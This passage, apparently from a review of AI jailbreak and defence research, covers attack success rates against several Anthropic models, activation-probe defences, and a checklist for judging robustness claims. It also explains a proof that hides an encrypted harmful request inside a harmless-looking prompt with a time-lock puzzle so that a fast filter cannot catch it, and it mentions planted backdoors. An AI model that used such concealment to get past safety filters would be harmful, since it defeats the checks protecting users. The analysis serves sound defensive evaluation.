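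One of the five defences, a detector that reads the model's activations, stopped at least 96% of the otherwise successful attempts from 11 of the 13 attacks. For the other two, a multi-turn attack and one that uses other languages, it stopped only 20% to 49%. Xu and colleagues consider this kind of defence promising but say it still needs testing against attacks designed to evade it.

Niloy and Rahaman tested only seven models, too few to support their conclusion that size does not predict robustness. Larger models tended to be safer, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship.

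Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks on each model: a search in which another model keeps rewriting the request, and a single persuasive rewrite with no feedback. Five models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and an attack counted as successful if at least four judged the answer harmful. The attack success rate was highest for the newest model, Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. The table gives the rates, in percent, under stricter and more lenient rules.

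| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| At least two | 9.91 | 4.13 | 9.75 |
| At least three | 8.68 | 3.53 | 9.35 |
| At least four | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All five | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 ranks safest under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on how many judges have to agree. Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale.

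A more serious problem with the Fable 5.1 comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a newer attacker model, so the higher rate may partly reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates across the board, and that instead the search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. This is a reasonable argument, but most of the increase came from the persuasive rewrite, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. That attack gets only one draft, so it may depend especially heavily on how well the attacker writes. Franco hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the matter.

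Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from answering less often. It gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. The persuasive rewrite still succeeded far less often on Fable 5 (0.7%) than on Fable 5.1 (9.5%). Empty replies protect against misuse, so the overall rates are the better guide to current risk. But many empty replies may frustrate legitimate users, which Franco's test couldn't assess because it included no harmless requests.

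### What a prompt filter can't guarantee

Testing can find weaknesses but can't prove that none are left. A mathematical guarantee would be better, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fast prompt filter can protect every possible language model. The result applies to filters that run much faster than the model, can't see its weights while in use, and must accept nearly all prompts from a varied source of harmless ones. The last condition rules out filters that block everything.

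The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. The standard one asks for

$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square $r$ over and over, $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$, which is much smaller. If $t$ is a billion and $n$ has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

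In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution $s$. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers, so the attacker can use them in place of the random choices that normally decide the wording of a harmless prompt. A specially built model recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

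Ball and colleagues accept that such a model is contrived. They prove that some models can't be protected this way, which rules out a universal guarantee but leaves open how well filters work on the models people use. Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe therefore goes further than their proof. The underlying problem is real, though, because a small filter may not understand everything that a large model can, as Prompt Guard's failure on Bengali suggests.

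The theorem doesn't cover filters that have as much computing time as the model, or probes that read the model's activations. It doesn't show that these defences work, but it gives a reason to prefer them to a small filter that sees only the prompt. A related theorem extends the limit to any filter with a realistic amount of computing time if the model and the attacker share a secret key, a situation that resembles a planted backdoor.

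Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that check the answer, even when the filters have more computing time than the model. The limit matters only when the harm itself is hard to recognise, as in a business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. A filter can still detect plain instructions for making a weapon.

### Checklist for a claim of robustness

- What can the attacker see, change and spend? Without an answer, nobody can check the claim.
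- How often did the same attacks succeed against the undefended model? If they rarely worked, the test had little to measure.
- Did the defence train on attacks like those in the test, as DAT did?
- Did anyone design an attack against this particular defence, and did that attack work on a control?
- Does the success rate count one attempt per target or the best of many?
- How many targets were there? A rate of zero on a few dozen is weak evidence.
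- Did people check the judge by reading full answers, including some that it had marked as safe?
- Do the safety and over-refusal figures come from the same version of the defence?
- Did the test cover every route open to the attacker, including, for an image generator, those that need no text prompt?
- Who ran the test, and could they have published a bad result?
- Has the model, the defence or the attacker's toolkit changed since the test? If so, someone needs to run it again.
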